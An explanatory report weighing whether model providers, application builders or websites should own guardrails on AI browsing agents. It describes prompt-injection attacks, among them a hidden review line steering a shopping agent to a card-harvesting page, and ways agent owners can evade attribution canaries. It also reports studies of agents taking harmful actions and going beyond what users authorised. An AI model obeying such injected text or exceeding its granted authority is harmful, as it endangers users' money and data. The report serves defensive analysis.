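# Who should own the guardrails on AI agents that browse arbitrary websites: the model provider, the application builder or the site

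## Browsing agents, the parties around them, and what it means to own a guardrail

A browsing agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps on websites (reading, clicking, typing, buying) to complete a task for a user. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, in January 2025. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) lists ordering groceries, booking reservations and buying event tickets as example tasks. Agents have since moved into ordinary browsers. In October 2026, ChatGPT's Work mode became able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in Chrome tabs the user already has open, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026).

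Most people who run websites had no part in building browsing agents. A guardrail is any rule or mechanism meant to keep an agent's actions within bounds. It can be a clause in a contract, a disposition trained into the model, or code that blocks a click. The company that trains the model, the company that builds a product around it, and the site the agent visits all supply some guardrails already. People disagree about which of them should be responsible for which guardrails, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what happens between a user's request and a click.

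### From request to click

The model never touches a web page. It receives a picture or description of one and returns a proposal, and other software does the clicking. Google, in its guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, breaks the cycle into four steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page.
2. The model returns a suggested action, such as a left click at a point on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, with a short statement of its purpose.
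3. Code in the application converts that point to a real position on the screen and performs the click in a browser.
4. The application takes a new screenshot, sends it back, and the cycle starts again from the model's next suggestion.

The loop ends when the model stops suggesting actions or when the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's version works much the same way, except that one reply can hold several actions in order, such as clicking a search field and then typing a word. Such a reply carries the status "completed" before anything has happened on the page, which is a little misleading. The status means only that the model has finished writing the reply.

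An application-side check is code that runs between the model's proposed click and the click itself, so it can refuse the click. In one of OpenAI's practice exercises, which uses a made-up parcel pickup page, the application allows only screenshots and a left click on one particular control. It checks the position again immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed.

Instead of screenshots, some applications give the model the page's text and a list of its buttons and fields. OpenAI recommends another method for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes a short program and the application runs it. One program can contain many clicks and a loop, so a check designed to inspect clicks one at a time would have to run inside the environment where the program runs.

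It also matters whose browser the agent uses, because an agent in the user's own browser can reach accounts the user is signed in to. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the Chrome extension lets ChatGPT act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn or Salesforce, if it has the right permissions. The visit comes from the user's machine and account, so the site may not be able to tell the agent from the user.

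A remote browser runs on someone else's server. The Czech outlet SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* notes that OpenAI operates one for its agents. Several smaller companies rent them to developers. A remote browser can start without saved passwords, history or open accounts, so an attacker who misleads the agent has less to steal. Much of that advantage is lost once the user signs in to an account there. The hosting company can also use network controls to restrict which sites the session can reach, so it too could own a guardrail.

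### Who the parties are

This report refers to four parties. The model provider trains the model and offers it to others. The application builder turns a model into a product by adding instructions, tools, permissions and an interface. The site is the operator of a website the agent visits, and it usually has no contract with the provider or the builder. The user is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent carries out.

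Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components, which map fairly well onto these parties. The model comes from the model provider. The harness (the instructions and limits under which the model operates) and the tools come mostly from the application builder, though users can often switch tools on and off. The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach. This is a sensible way to describe an agent, but it includes websites only as part of the environment and leaves out that their operators have wishes of their own.

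One company often holds two of the roles. OpenAI trains its GPT models and builds ChatGPT, so it is both model provider and application builder, and ChatGPT also works inside Google's browser, Chrome. OpenAI had its own browser, Atlas, for ten months, but decided to close it (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026), and it stopped working on 9 August 2026. Google trains Gemini, makes Chrome, and builds Auto Browse, a feature that fills shopping carts and makes reservations, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features*. Other companies build agents on models they don't control. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models, so it has to ask OpenAI if it wants the model itself to behave differently.

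### What outsiders can see

HubSpot's arrangement is closer to the norm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, covers 30 prominent agents, almost all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. A change to one of these models can therefore improve or weaken safety in many products at once. Evaluators' work is also easier because they have only a handful of models to study. However, Staufer's team warns that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance, because so much depends on the tools and permissions around it.

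The method limits what the survey can establish. The team started from 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met its tests of agency, impact and practicality (among other things, an agent had to be publicly available and usable for general purposes). Seven researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They ran no experiments. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 23% responded and only 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments. The survey describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and one of its five browser agents, Atlas, no longer exists.

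The survey rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants are at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents are at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, the user only gives approval. The researchers found no way for a user of Perplexity's Comet browser to step in between sending the request and the end of the task. Other browser agents paused for approval, but only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Newer products may be more cautious. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's Chrome extension, by default, asks for the user's permission before it works with each new site.

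Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, containment, third-party testing and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (13 agents) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser (5 agents) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat (12 agents) | 42 of 96 | 44% |

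An earlier summary, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave a figure of 64% for browser agents and ranked them worst. I would put little weight on the ranking, because the group has only five products and a couple of entries are enough to change the order.

An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public statement, and a developer may have safeguards that it does not describe. Still, of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

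### Three senses of owning

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* attributes part of this to the layering of the products, in which "no single entity bears clear responsibility". But responsibility for a guardrail consists of three jobs: building it, running it while the agent is working, and answering for it when it fails.

Google builds the confirmation guardrail for its browsing model, but the application builder and the user run it. Google's safety system examines each action the model proposes and can attach the verdict "require_confirmation", for instance to a payment. The application then "must prompt the end-user for confirmation" before it goes ahead, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, and the user decides. The guardrail therefore depends on the builder to implement the prompt. Google's sample code for this step is a placeholder that prints the reason for the warning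 and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so an application that used it unchanged would approve every flagged action without asking the user.

Builders also decide whether to turn on Google's detector for hostile instructions in screenshots, which is off by default. They can ask for some categories of confirmation to be disabled, although the model may still require confirmation.

When OpenAI tells developers that "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup", it means that the application runs them. Contracts and law determine who pays, or who has to explain and fix the problem, if a permission turns out to be too wide. That party may have neither built nor run the permission mechanism.

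### Four kinds of trouble

Who should own a guardrail also depends on what it is for. In its system card for Operator, OpenAI sorted the risks by whether the website, the user or the model might be "misaligned", meaning at odds with what the agent is supposed to do.

A page can contain an attack on the agent, usually a prompt injection, which is text placed in a page or other external data that the model treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Anyone who can post a comment or review where an agent will read it can try this, not only the site's operator, who may know nothing about it.

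A user can use the agent to harm a site or other people, for example by sending spam or committing fraud. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't help in these cases, because the agent is doing what the user wants.

The agent can make mistakes or go beyond its task, for example by buying something when the user wanted only a price comparison. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. That was an early model, so its error rate is a poor guide to current ones.

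OpenAI's scheme does not cover cases where the user and the site want different things and neither is malicious. For example, Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity maintains that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* points out that the site may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms, and that it often cannot tell that an agent has arrived.

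In this last kind of trouble, the parties disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. If a shopper wants to send an agent and a shop wants only human visitors, better engineering will not settle what the guardrail should do. By contrast, when a page attacks the agent or the agent blunders, the user and an honest site both want the action stopped, and when a user commits fraud, nearly everyone except the user wants it stopped.

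### A printer

An invented case shows most of these difficulties. A small company sells a shopping assistant. It buys access to a model from a large provider, and wrote the instructions, the browser controls and the confirmation screen itself. A user asks the assistant to buy a laser printer for no more than $250 and have it delivered to her office. The assistant works in her browser, where she is signed in to a retailer that has her card on file. The retailer's terms ban AI agents.

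The assistant finds three suitable printers and reads their customer reviews. This is an ordinary task for such an agent, and Google lists gathering product information, prices and reviews as one use. One review contains a line in white type on a white background telling AI assistants to complete the order through a link, which leads to a page outside the retailer's site that collects card details. A stranger wrote the review, but the retailer is displaying it.

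The model provider has a contract with the small company, and the small company has one with the user. The retailer has no contract with either company. It would say that its terms bind the user, though she has probably never read them.

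## The case for the model provider

The small company behind the shopping assistant may never have thought about white text on a white background. Large model providers have. Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that sort inputs into harmless and suspect) over what its browser agent reads, and they look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. The argument for making the model provider responsible for guardrails has five premises:

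1. A few providers stand behind most agents.
2. The model reads every page the agent reads, so the provider has a chance to catch whatever is there.
3. A provider serves many applications and can notice a pattern that no single builder would see.
4. A fix made once in the model reaches every application that uses it.
5. Providers can afford research that a small builder cannot.

The first premise is well supported, since many of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the same three families of models. This dependence also exposes many products to one provider's price changes and outages. However, nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers, so some customers who dislike one provider's guardrails can switch to another's.

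European law comes closest to adopting the argument. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act puts its most specific and demanding duties against misuse on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies nearer to the user mostly face general requirements on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management. (The Act also uses "provider" more widely, for anyone who develops an AI system and markets it under their own name, so an application builder can be one too.)

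Few people argue that the model provider alone should own the guardrails. Anthropic says its safeguards are no guarantee, and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) treats weaknesses in the model as a joint problem for providers and builders, with checks outside the model as a backstop. So the debate is about how much of the work the provider can do.

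### The provider's tools

The first argument for the model provider is that it controls training. Anthropic trains its models to recognise prompt injections and, in ambiguous situations, rewards them for pausing to ask instead of guessing. On complex tasks the model checks in with the user about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This suggests the training has some effect, but the company was measuring its own products, and a count of pauses doesn't show whether the model pauses at the right moments.

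Training has a clear advantage over written instructions in long tasks. A model can hold only so much text at once, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* warns that during a long task the application may have to cut some of it, including the safety rules at the beginning. A trained disposition doesn't get cut because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes classifiers that scan the screenshots and other results a customer's application sends back while the agent is running. When a classifier finds a likely prompt injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Builders whose products have no human to ask can contact Anthropic to turn this protection off.

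Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's computer-use model to its own customers, documents three checks. One scans the screenshot for malicious instructions, another tests whether the current site is relevant to the conversation, and a third flags sensitive sites. The last two work only if the application supplies the page's address. When a check is triggered, the application receives a warning along with the model's next proposed action.

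Providers also guard against misuse by their users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that are meant to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. Operator refused some high-risk tasks outright.

Moneyoval, a secondary source that deserves some caution, reports that Anthropic's browser agent blocks sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content by default, and that users can adjust the settings. Anthropic can set these blocks because it built the browser extension as well as the model. When another company builds the application, that company's code controls where the browser may go.

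A provider can also suspend an account for breaking its usage terms. If the account belongs to a builder with thousands of customers, suspension would cut off all of them because of one customer's violation. OpenAI lets builders attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, which makes it possible to act against that user alone.

### Does the provider see enough?

*SEAM* (2026) tests the second premise directly. It gave agents tasks in which the harm was visible only on the screen, and compared their behaviour with and without an extra sentence in the user's instruction describing the hazard. With the sentence, every general-purpose model took harmful actions in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. Without it, the rate was 16.3 to 80.7 percentage points higher across ten model configurations. The pages were identical in both conditions, so the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to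 apply it to what was on the screen. Two models built specially for computer use took harmful actions in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases even with the warning.

Proprietary models took the harmful action far less often. They also left much of the harmless work undone, so part of their good record may come from doing little. Access to the page gives the provider a chance to catch a problem, but the model can still miss it. This weakness does not obviously count against the provider's case, because better training could fix it for everyone, while a builder can't fix it by adding a sentence about each hazard unless it can predict the hazards.

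An easier argument to defend is that the provider can see activity across many applications. Anthropic, for example, monitors live traffic to block attacks as they occur. If the same hidden instruction reached a hundred builders' shopping assistants, each builder might see one odd order, while the provider could see all hundred copies of the instruction.

A model provider's fixes reach applications built by others, at least those that use the provider's own tools. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it promised to share what it learned with anyone building a browsing agent on its models. Its classifiers now run in those builders' applications without the builders having to do any work. The company still tells users of its own extension that browsing "carries inherent risks".

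The evidence on research budgets also favours providers. Anthropic has an internal team that continuously attacks its browser agent, and it enters outside competitions that compare agents' resistance to attack. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the four agents with their own safety documents all came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the three with documented outside testing came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But a company that can afford research need not publish any. Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, had public information in only one of the index's eight safety fields, which tied it for last place.

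### Tracing an agent to an account

Only model providers also have a record of which account made each call to the model. If a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods a shop's server with requests, the shop can see the requests but not who is behind them. The provider has the account on record, but no efficient way to work out which of its many sessions the shop is complaining about.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of connecting the two "agent attribution". It cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where attribution came only when the company's investigation connected with OpenAI's separate one. Watermarks in a model's text wouldn't solve the problem, because they can at best identify the model, not the customer using it.

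Their method sends a signal the other way. Someone plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the provider then looks for it in the logs:

1. An authority acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary and records when the agent read it.
2. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
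3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can warn, slow or suspend the account itself, or return the result for investigation.

The simplest canary is an odd string of characters, such as a made-up returns code in a support message. If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, the code usually enters the model's input and appears unchanged in the log. The team recovered every code it planted in conversations and in the server responses of its hacking exercises. Ordinary processing can remove a code before the model sees it, but when another model first extracted a web page's content, the visible codes with reported results still got through more than 60% of the time.

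An owner who wants to hide can destroy exact codes by running software that rewrites each page before the model reads it. In these cases the team uses properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's purpose and layout. Each property is common, so only a combination can identify a session. The authority secretly picks *k* properties at random from a list of *n*, and the provider reports a match when a session has at least *m* of those *k*.

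To escape, the owner has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the *k* chosen properties without knowing which they are. The conversation tests used a list of *n* = 30 properties. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, an owner who removed a fixed half of the list would escape half the time, and one who wanted to be certain of escaping would have to remove 28 of the 30. The agent needs these properties to do its job, so removing them makes it perform worse.

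The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, on pages from the public web archive Common Crawl, and on an agent solving hacking exercises. The table gives results for five planted properties. "Reworded" means the owner paraphrased everything. "Targeted" means the owner knew the full list of properties and rewrote every one it found.

| Setting | Matches needed | Found, no evasion | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
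|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Conversations are vulnerable to targeted rewriting because they are short and each property appears in few places. With nine planted properties, recovery under the same attack was 84.7%. The rewriting more than doubled the messages' length and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. An owner who also knows the matching threshold could discard any input that shows too many listed properties. In tests at stricter settings, this filter discarded 84.0% of ordinary conversations or 45.9% of ordinary web pages.

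False matches are a bigger problem than they appear from the detection rates. If 100,000 unrelated web sessions were active during the window, a 10.6% false-match rate would produce 10,600 wrong matches. Planting seven properties and requiring six to match lowers the rate to 0.23%, but that would still flag 230 unrelated sessions and find only 76.7% of the marked ones. This version therefore gives investigators a shortlist, which Chocron and colleagues want reviewed before anyone acts on it.

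The results for web pages and hacking exercises may also overstate how well the detector works, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more data. The team did not compare examples of equal length or test the method on a provider's live logs.

To make this work, providers would need to keep inputs, outputs, times and account details for a limited period, and be able to search every session in a given time window. They would also have to authenticate each request, keep an audit record and hide the request from the account's owner.

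Even a correct match may not identify the user. In the printer example, the account belongs to the small company that built the assistant. Investigators would need that company's records, or an end-user identifier of the kind OpenAI offers, to find the shopper.

### What the user allowed

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot make agents safe because whether an action is harmful can depend on the user's permission. A shopper, for example, may not have agreed to let an assistant spend more than $250 or send her card details to a stranger's page. A model can learn to recognise a defamatory answer because it is harmful whoever asked for it. But the same command to delete user 7731 may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user authorised.

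Their condition is that the authority an action *a* exercises must lie within the authority *A* that the user granted, written auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*. They conclude that because *A* is missing from the model's input, training can only teach the model to react to surface features of the text.

The evidence comes from three studies. In one, retrieved content contained a planted instruction to "demonstrate" account deletion by removing a real user. The original model refused, but a version trained to reject injections carried out 78% of such attacks, because they contained none of the wording it had learned to associate with danger. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Another study found that leading models without such a defence used only the authority a task needed in under 15% of requests, partly because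 broad tools require fewer details than narrow ones.

This objection is serious, but it overstates how little the model can know. The shopper's request contains the $250 limit, and a builder can write other limits into the model's instructions. *SEAM* shows that one sentence can change what most general models do. The 78% figure comes from a defence added to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), so it shows that safety training can backfire, but not whether the large providers' own training does.

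The provider cannot verify a claim on a web page that the user has already approved a purchase, because it has no independent record to check the claim against. It also may not know what the application connects to. In Anthropic's design, the application runs every action in its own environment, which could be an empty test browser or one signed in to a company's payroll.

Li and Zhao propose that a program outside the model keep a record of what the user has permitted and check each action against it. They also see this as a reason to remove the defences inside the model, which goes too far. They acknowledge that specifying those permissions for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem, and where the record has gaps, the model's own judgment may be the only thing left to stop a bad action.

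### Models outside the provider's reach

Providers also have trouble enforcing guardrails on open-weight models, because someone who runs one on their own machines can retrain it and leave out the classifiers, and has no account to suspend. *Regulating AI Agents* says that anyone with stolen weights can bypass later safeguards and redeploy the model in unsafe ways, and the same is true of anyone who downloads published weights.

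Chocron and colleagues' method excludes self-hosted models but includes open models that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run for customers, because those companies can also log the calls. In these cases, the company hosting the model can trace an agent, even though it may have had no part in training the model.

The usual reply is that people with bad intentions still prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to set up. Chocron et al. cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that provider guardrails are worth having. They are weaker evidence about what most attackers use, since a provider can discover and report abuse of its own service but can't see a model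 running on someone's own computer. The reply will also be less convincing if open models catch up. Meanwhile, a site can't assume that a visiting agent uses a provider's hosted model.

### Whose rules

Some people want more open models because they don't trust the providers. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn about agents that dominant technology companies, or companies hoping to become dominant, control and run in their own interest. They expect these agents to gather intimate knowledge of their users, favour the company's own or paying sellers' products, and become harder to leave as they learn a user's habits.

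The more of a person's online life goes through one agent, the more its maker can monitor what that person does and block what its guardrails forbid, whether or not those rules are legitimate. Kapoor and his co-authors note that training a model to follow such rules doesn't yet hold up against determined attackers, though it constrains most ordinary users. If so, a provider's rules may most restrict the people least likely to do harm. For example, a default block on financial sites might prevent a theft, but it also stops people from using an agent on their own bank's site until they find the setting that turns it off.

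Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which users would control and which would serve only those users' interests. These would probably need open-weight models and public access to computing power. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a decentralised system would be riskier and might embolden malicious users. They suggest credentials for agents, and clearinghouses to guard transactions against fraud and manipulation. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty to its user.

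A defender of the provider can answer that many guardrails don't restrict the user. A classifier that catches the hidden line in the printer review gives the shopper more control over her purchase, because it stops a stranger from redirecting it. The objection is much stronger against refusals and blocked categories, where the provider overrides what the user asked for. Users can switch providers, which helps a little, but they don't have many to choose from.

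Attribution raises the same concern, because to find one harmful session, a provider has to keep and search the sessions of everyone who was active at the time. Chocron's design never shows unrelated sessions to the authority that made the request, but it doesn't limit what the provider can see.

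## The case for the application builder

Li and Zhao wanted a program outside the model to record what the user has permitted and check each action against that record. The application builder is the obvious party to supply this program. In the printer example, the small company knows the task and the budget, and it chose to let the assistant work in the shopper's signed-in browser. If the hidden text leads the model to propose visiting the page that collects card details, the company's code can still block the visit.

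In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, the founder of FillApp, bases his argument on a year of operating a browser agent. He thinks current models are already capable enough, so the software around them determines whether an agent works and whether it is safe. He considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and employer's systems, and he wants code to set the limits instead of the model's judgement. His main measurement, a success rate of about 85% on the 53 browser challenges in WebGames, shows how often the agent finishes a task but not whether the limits protect anyone.

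Google (2026) takes a similar view in its guidance for builders whose agents use WebMCP, which lets websites offer ready-made tools to an agent in the browser. Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside a model, because models are probabilistic. It tells builders to add both deterministic guardrails (code that treats the same input the same way every time) and probabilistic ones, which rely on a model's judgement.

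The deterministic guardrails are fairly simple. The application should reject any tool response above a set length, because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room and can crowd needed information out of the model's context. It should keep the agent to sites relevant to the task. It should also treat every tool as one that changes something, and ask the user before running it, unless the site has marked it as read-only. This last rule offers limited protection because a dishonest site could mark a harmful tool as read-only.

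Google's suggested probabilistic guardrails include encoding outside text in Base64, which stops the text from imitating the application's own markers but makes it about a third longer. Google also suggests a "critic", a separate model that compares each planned tool call with the user's request.

### Where the agent may go

The simplest application-side check is an allowlist, which lists the only sites the agent may visit or the only actions it may take. An assistant that can open only one retailer's site can't follow a link to a stranger's payment page. After researchers reported vulnerabilities to Browser Use, which makes a framework for building browsing agents, the company acknowledged that protection against prompt injection requires measures such as lists of permitted domains and accounts with limited privileges, according to *Mind the Web* (2025).

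An allowlist doesn't protect against anything that goes wrong on a permitted site, such as a fake review that steers the assistant to a worse printer. It also conflicts with the purpose of a general browsing agent. If the shopper asks for the cheapest suitable printer anywhere, nobody can list in advance every site the assistant might need.

Google builds the Chrome agent's list of permitted sites during the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins (an origin is roughly a website's address). The agent can only read from one set, but can also click and type on the other. Before the agent visits a new origin, a gating function that has no contact with page content decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The model never receives embedded material, such as advertisements, from unrelated origins. Chrome also restricts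 web addresses generated by the model to known public ones, because a made-up address can leak private data in its text.

This design lets the agent use new sites across the open web, which a fixed list can't do. But a model, a variant of the critic that vets the agent's actions, decides whether a new page is relevant, so the agent can gain access to a page that the model wrongly judges relevant. The design was also not fully built in December 2025, when the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

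Limits on moving data between sites have a similar problem. Browsers already stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent can copy and paste across sites as a person does. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 28 linked test websites and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information from one site to another. A ban on such movement would have blocked 39% of the tasks, though the team chose the tasks to include this kind of work, so the share in real use could be quite different. A ban would also miss leaks within a single site, such as an agent posting someone's account details in a public comment.

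The team's own system labels each part of a page by whether its content is trustworthy and who may see it, and asks the user to approve only actions that break a rule. With at most eight approvals, it completed more tasks than two rival designs that the team had adjusted to give the same guarantees.

However, the site's operator has to supply the labels, because only the operator knows which parts of the page strangers wrote. On a site the user has listed as trusted, the system trusts any unlabeled content. If the retailer forgot to label its reviews, the system would treat the hidden line about the printer as the retailer's own text, and the application builder couldn't fix this without the retailer's cooperation.

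### What the agent can use

Some checks limit the damage a misled agent can do. Chrome asks the user before signing in to a site through Google's password manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. Once signed in, though, the agent can still order goods and send messages from the account.

The builder usually decides which account the agent gets, so it can limit what the agent can do by choosing an account with fewer privileges. For agents inside a company, AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends passing the user's identity to each data source. The source can then refuse requests for records the user isn't allowed to see, even if the agent's code doesn't check.

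An isolated browser, such as a remote one with no saved accounts, takes more upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation for the company's coding tool as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. A browsing agent always needs the network, so the most isolation it can have is a separate browser that can reach only certain sites.

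Spending and rate limits work best when they take account of an agent's earlier actions. A cap of $250 per purchase would have allowed the assistant to buy five printers at $200 each. A cap on total spending needs rules that can refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes, and AWS has released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing such rules. The cap still depends on reading the price correctly, and on an arbitrary site the price comes from the page. MarketBeat, in an automated news alert, describes an Amazon gateway that enforces budgets for model use, but these limit what a company pays to run its agents, not what the agents buy. A limit on page requests would protect sites too, for example from the misconfigured price monitor that floods a shop's server.

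Logs can't stop anything by themselves. Chrome shows each step as the agent takes it, so a user who is watching can pause the agent or take over. Google advises builders to check their logs for unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in the amount of text the agent processes. The builder's own log can also show which shopper an action was for.

### Asking the user

Parker writes that Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before visiting a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites, and before signing in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, it "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because the agent first has to recognise the step. Zverev and colleagues explain that this is hard because the same click command can follow a link or delete an account, and the application can't tell beforehand which one the site's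 code determines it will do.

People also have to read the approval prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts, an Anthropic figure that secondary reports often cite. The prompts came from Claude Code, a programming tool that asked before running commands or changing files. The figure alone doesn't show that the reviews were "theater", though gu-log (2026) cited it as evidence of that on 26 March 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved those too.

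Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

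The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. The fall over a session could also partly reflect people who click quickly reaching fifty prompts sooner. Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a builder shouldn't rely on a long series of confirmations as its main defence. A shopper might still pay attention to a single question about paying $250, and Chrome's approach of asking at a few important moments fits the evidence better.

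An agent can also ask the user to approve its whole plan once. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code, where the user can edit the plan before work starts and interrupt later. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. A browsing agent's plan could set the budget and the number of purchases, but it can't list pages the agent hasn't found yet.

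Anthropic's auto mode replaces the user's routine approvals with a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In October 2026, the company said automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

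The classifier complicates the builder's case. It is a check in the application, but it uses a model to make its judgments, and Anthropic makes both the application and the model. The company selling the shopping assistant would have to buy or train a similar classifier.

### Enforcement outside the agent

A check is easier to evade if it runs where the agent can reach it. A model can ignore a rule in its instructions, and an agent that writes and runs programs might alter a rule stored among its own files. In December 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced Greenlight, a service that keeps the rules elsewhere. As Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the preview version, it works in four steps:

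1. The builder selects documents such as procedures and security standards, and a language model drafts rules from them.
2. Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical logic. It looks for rules that conflict and for paths by which the agent could reach something outside its approved access.
3. The team sees which recorded actions a proposed rule would have blocked, and decides whether to approve it.
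4. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks any that breaks an approved rule. It denies access to tools and network destinations unless the team has allowed them.

Automated reasoning is meant to find problems that ordinary testing would miss, because it covers every combination in the model of the system rather than only the cases someone thought of. Suppose an airline's agent may cancel bookings and make new ones, but must never leave a passenger stranded. Automated reasoning might produce a counterexample in which the agent cancels a flight before it has secured another seat.

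ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports the sales argument of Matt Garman, the head of AWS. If an agent makes an error 0.1% of the time, he said, it has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job. Garman also claimed that the mathematics leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule.

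His colleague Shawn Bice was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends for *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said the proof holds only for the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled. It can't show that the customer chose the right rules. Amazon has a lot to gain from a more generous reading. Garman says lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents into production, and Amazon sells the computing those agents would run on. Amazon also makes an AI model and owns a shop that has objected to Perplexity's browsing agent. Early customers Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, have so far announced only plans, so Greenlight has no public results.

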